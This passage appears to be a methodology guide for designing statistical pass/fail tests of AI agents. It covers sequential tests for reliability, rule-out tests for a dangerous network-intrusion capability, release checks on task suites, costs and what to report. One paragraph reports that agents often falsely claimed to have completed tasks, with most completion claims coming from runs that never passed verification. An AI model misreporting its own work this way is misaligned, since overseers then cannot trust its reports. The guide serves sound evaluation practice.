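The designs below cover a reliability claim on one task, a rule-out claim, and a release check on a large suite. Each assumes a cost of $1,000 per attempt, which readers can replace with their own figure. Real costs vary widely. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, and always less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports about $400 for one agent's attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper, plus $66 for grading it. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged $397 per command-line task under a three-hour limit.

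Failed attempts can cost much more than successful ones, because the agent often keeps working until it runs out of time. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra cost $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task, at list prices without discounts for reused text. At those prices, 71 successful attempts would cost about $7,200 and 29 unsuccessful ones about $19,300. An agent that passes a rule-out test fails every attempt, so the tester should budget for the higher price.

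### A reliability claim on one critical task

Suppose an agent will restore a company's database from backups, and a failed attempt could destroy data. The tester sets the unacceptable success rate at 95%, the acceptable success rate at 99%, the false-pass risk at 5% and the false-fail risk at 10%. Accendo Reliability uses the same two rates in a quality-control example, stated as failure rates of 5% and 1%.

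An SPRT for these rates and risks, capped at 231 attempts, has the following stopping points:

| Failures so far | Agent fails if the latest failure came by attempt | Agent passes on reaching attempt | Agent at 99% has passed by then | Cost at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 71 | 49% | $71,000 |
| 1 | – | 111 | 72% | $111,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 151 | 84% | $151,000 |
| 3 | 65 | 191 | 89% | $191,000 |
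| 4 | 105 | 231 | 92% | $231,000 |

An agent with five failures would need 271 attempts to pass, so under this cap it fails the test at its fifth failure. Counting undecided agents as fails can only turn passes into fails, so the cap can't raise the false-pass risk. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, similarly ends without a certificate if the available episodes run out.

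Capping the test at 231 attempts raises the false-fail risk to 8.3%, which is within the 10% limit. A cap of 191 would save up to $40,000 but raise the risk to 10.9%.

The alternative is the fixed (153, 3) plan, which allows three failures in 153 attempts. Both tests in this comparison stop as soon as the verdict is certain:

| | Capped SPRT | (153, 3) plan |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass risk | 4.9% | 4.9% |
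| False-fail risk | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Average cost, agent at 99% | $102,000 | $149,000 |
| Average cost, agent at 95% | $59,000 | $79,000 |
| Maximum cost | $231,000 | $153,000 |

Wald's formulas give average lengths of 96 and 48 attempts for the SPRT, but these are too low because the formulas don't account for overshoot. The SPRT saves $47,000 on average when the agent is good, but about one in ten tests of a good agent runs longer than the fixed plan's maximum. A tester who can't spend more than $153,000 should use the fixed plan.

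Running the SPRT one attempt at a time would be slow, since 102 attempts of five hours each take three weeks. The tester can instead use the stopping points to schedule batches, with 25 attempts in the first, 46 in the second and 40 in each of up to four more. Each batch after the first ends at a point where the agent can pass, so a passing agent wastes no attempts. On average, a good agent uses 103 attempts instead of 102, and a bad one uses 75 instead of 59. The test takes at most 30 hours if the tester can run 46 attempts at once. The tester still has to process the attempts in each batch in the order they were launched.

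A tester can also shorten the test by accepting higher risks. RAC, a reliability center of the US Defense Department, gives an example of an SPRT in which both risks are 12.8%. With those risks, this design would pass an agent with no failures after 47 attempts instead of 71, but it would also pass about one in eight agents at the unacceptable rate, which is hard to justify when a failure destroys data.

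Testers don't have to calculate their own boundaries. IEC's *Reliability testing* (2019), an international standard for product tests, contains ready-made SPRTs with low caps and lists the true risks of each. According to the publisher's summary, the plans also suit a single item tested repeatedly, because IEC assumes only that trials are independent and have the same chance of success.

A pass supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent succeeds at this task at least 95% of the time under the test conditions. An agent with a 99% success rate should usually pass, but a pass doesn't support a claim of 99%, because an agent with a 97% success rate also passes 29% of the time.

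### A rule-out claim for a dangerous task

Suppose the task is to break into a simulated company network, and the tester wants to show that the agent succeeds in less than 10% of attempts. The agent passes the test if none of its 29 attempts succeeds, and the test stops at the first success. An agent at the unacceptable rate of 10% would have a 4.7% chance of passing, which is the false-pass risk. If the false-fail risk is 10%, the acceptable rate is about 0.36%.

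The test is cheapest when the agent is most capable:

| Agent's success rate at the dangerous task | Agent passes | Average attempts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost never | 2 | $2,000 |
| 30% | 0.003% | 3.3 | $3,300 |
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.5 | $9,500 |
| 1% | 75% | 25 | $25,000 |
| 0.36% | 90% | 28 | $28,000 |

The test costs at most $29,000. A quarter of agents with a 1% success rate fail it, although their rate is far below the limit. This is usually acceptable for a dangerous ability, because the developer needs to know about even one success.

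Stopping at the first success gives little information about how capable the agent is. A success on the third attempt shows only that p is above 1.7%. A tester who wants to estimate the cost of an attack should complete all 29 attempts, even though the first success already makes the verdict a fail.

A tester who wants to allow one success can use the (46, 1) plan to certify the same 10% limit, but must choose that plan before the first attempt.

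The 10% limit applies to a single attempt. An agent that passes could still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If the real threat is an attacker with ten tries, the tester should set the limit on the overall chance:

| Overall chance in ten tries to rule out | Attempts, all unsuccessful | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | $44,000 |
| 25% | 105 | $105,000 |
| 10% | 285 | $285,000 |
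| 1% | 2,981 | $2,981,000 |

These numbers hold only if the attacker's chance on each try never rises above the agent's success rate in the test.

If full attempts are too expensive, the tester can test the stages of the task separately, which takes far fewer attempts but needs more assumptions.

The token limit matters as much as the number of attempts. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. An agent that fails 29 attempts at 50 million tokens might therefore succeed at 200 million. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer attempts could bring out more ability.

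The grader can also miss successes. If it detects only 80% of them, the same claim requires 36 failed attempts instead of 29.

After a pass, the tester can write: "With 95% confidence, the agent completes this task in less than 10% of attempts with these tools, instructions and token limit." With 44 failed attempts, the tester can add that someone making ten attempts under the same conditions has less than a 50% chance of succeeding even once.

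### A release check on a large suite

A developer updates an office agent every month and wants to know whether it still handles customers' requests reliably. The tester draws 124 tasks at random from a large collection that represents those requests and runs the agent once on each. The agent passes if it fails at most two tasks.

This plan sets the unacceptable average rate at 95%, with a false-pass risk of 5.0%, and the acceptable rate at 99.5%, with a false-fail risk of 2.5%. An agent that averages 99% passes 87% of the time, so a developer who expects about that rate should use the larger (181, 4) plan instead.

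The maximum cost is $124,000. If the tester runs the tasks in random order and stops at the third failure, the average cost falls to about $59,000 for an agent at 95% and to $15,000 for one at 80%, but is still about $122,000 for one at 99.5%. For a regular release check, running all 124 tasks at once may be better because the results come sooner and the developer gets a fuller list of failures to fix.

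The design is much cheaper than testing each task separately. *AgentAssay* considers a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 attempts each, enough to detect a drop of ten percentage points in any one scenario. It estimates that the suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per attempt. At $1,000 per attempt, the same 5,000 attempts would cost $5 million.

The cheaper test supports a weaker statement: "With 95% confidence, the agent succeeds on average at least 95% of the time on tasks drawn from this collection." An agent that always fails on 1% of requests and always succeeds on the rest passes this test 87% of the time. If that 1% consists of requests to delete customer records, the agent can pass even though it always fails on the most serious requests.

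The tester can partly address this by recording severe failures separately. If no severe failures occur in the 124 attempts, their average rate is below 2.4%. A particularly dangerous task needs its own test under the first design.

Requiring several tests for one release makes it harder for good agents to pass, but does not raise the false-pass risk. Suppose the developer uses the capped SPRT on two critical tasks and the 124-task check on everything else. If the results are independent and the agent succeeds 99% of the time on each test, it has a 73% chance of passing all three. The tests then cost about $328,000 on average if each one runs to its verdict.

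Each release needs a new random draw, because the developer may have fixed the agent's failures on last month's tasks.

### The rules side by side

This table compares the three designs with three common rules:

| Rule | A pass shows, at 95% confidence | Agent at 80% passes | Agent at 99% passes | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | p above 0.3% | almost always | almost always | $16,000 |
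| Ten in a row within 50 attempts | p above 55% | 72% | over 99.9% | $50,000 |
| Five of five | p above 55% | 33% | 95% | $5,000 |
| Design one: capped SPRT | p at least 95% | almost never | 92% | $231,000 |
| Design two: no success in 29 attempts | p below 10% | almost never | almost never | $29,000 |
| Design three: at most two failures in 124 random tasks | average p at least 95% | almost never | 87% | $124,000 |

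For design two, a success means that the agent completed the dangerous task, so both the 80% and the 99% agent should fail.

The five-of-five rule and the streak rule certify the same rate, but the streak rule can take ten times as many attempts, and the extra attempts mostly give the agent more chances to pass. A tester with $50,000 to spend on a reliability claim would learn more by running 50 attempts and allowing no failures, which certifies 94%, or one failure, which certifies 91%.

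### What to fix in advance and what to report

Before the first attempt, the tester should write down:

- the claim, including whether it covers one task, every task in a suite or an average
- the unacceptable and acceptable rates, and the risk allowed at each
- the number of attempts or the stopping rule, with any cap and the verdict for an undecided test
- the model version, tools, instructions, reasoning effort, and token and time limits
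- how to draw the tasks and how to keep attempts independent
- what counts as a success, who grades it and how many grades people will check
- which technical errors trigger a rerun, how many reruns are allowed and what happens if an attempt never gets a result
- whether the developer may change the agent and try again, and how the rule accounts for the extra chances

A tester who expects to watch the results and stop when they look good should choose an anytime-valid test from the start.

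The time limit can change the result as much as the choice of model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 42% of the solved tasks took more than an hour. One model, Hunyuan hy4, ranked fourth of 15 with three hours per task but would have ranked ninth with one hour. A tester who chose the limit after seeing such results could pick one that favors a pass or one that favors a fail.

The agent's own report of success is a poor basis for grading. Li and colleagues used software that checked each claim of completion and sent the agent back to work if the claim was wrong. Runs that never passed the check produced 92% of all the claims. The same software could make a reliability test too easy, because it gives the agent feedback and further chances that it may not have in real use. The tester should therefore decide in advance whether the first claim ends the attempt.

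After the test, the tester should report:

- the number of attempts and successes, for each task where possible
- the pass rule, its two risks and the bound that the result supports
- all crashes, reruns and missing attempts
- the set-up and the grader's measured error rates
- any earlier tests of the same agent, including failed ones
- the total cost, including failed attempts and grading

For design one, the tester might report, "The agent succeeded in 110 of 111 attempts and passed. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing this test, which allows up to 231 attempts." The tester should not present the observed 99.1% success rate as an unbiased estimate of p, because the test stopped when the record was good enough to pass.

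Missing attempts belong in the report even when they seem unlikely to matter. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, for example, OpenAI states that it ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges because of infrastructure problems. Without that note, a reader would assume the score covered the whole benchmark.

Publishing the individual results also helps other testers save money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a leaderboard whose 21,730 agent attempts cost about $40,000, and estimates that running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. It says that laboratories, academics and auditors often pay for overlapping tests because published scores omit the software, prompts and random seeds. Testers may have to withhold the transcripts for dangerous tasks, but they can usually still publish the counts and settings.

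### When only ten attempts are affordable

With a budget of $10,000, no pass rule can certify 95% reliability with 95% confidence. The tester can still report the bound that ten attempts support:

| Successes in ten attempts | Reliability claim: p is at least | Rule-out claim: p is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 61% |
| 4 | 15% | 70% |
| 5 | 22% | 78% |
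| 6 | 30% | 85% |
| 7 | 39% | 91% |
| 8 | 49% | 96% |
| 9 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 74% | 100% |

Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, and the tester should choose the column before the test. The table assumes that the tester planned exactly ten attempts and did not stop there because the results looked good.

According to this table, AISI's results for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint imply a success rate of at least 30% on The Last Ones and at least 8.7% on Cooling Tower.

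Ten attempts can also refute a reliability claim. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would fail three or more of ten attempts only about 1% of the time. At a true success rate of 99%, it would fail two or more only 0.4% of the time. A developer can therefore use ten attempts to screen out poor agents before paying for a full test, provided the full test either excludes those attempts or has a rule that includes them from the outset.

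If the tester may get more funding later, they can use the betting test for 95%, with a bet on 99%, and resume it when the funding arrives. Ten successes raise the bettor's wealth from $1 to $1.51, and passing requires $20.

If the claim is about average success across many kinds of task, the tester should attempt ten randomly drawn tasks once each. For a critical task, the tester should make all ten attempts on that task and report: "The agent succeeded in all ten attempts. With 95% confidence, its success rate is at least 74%."
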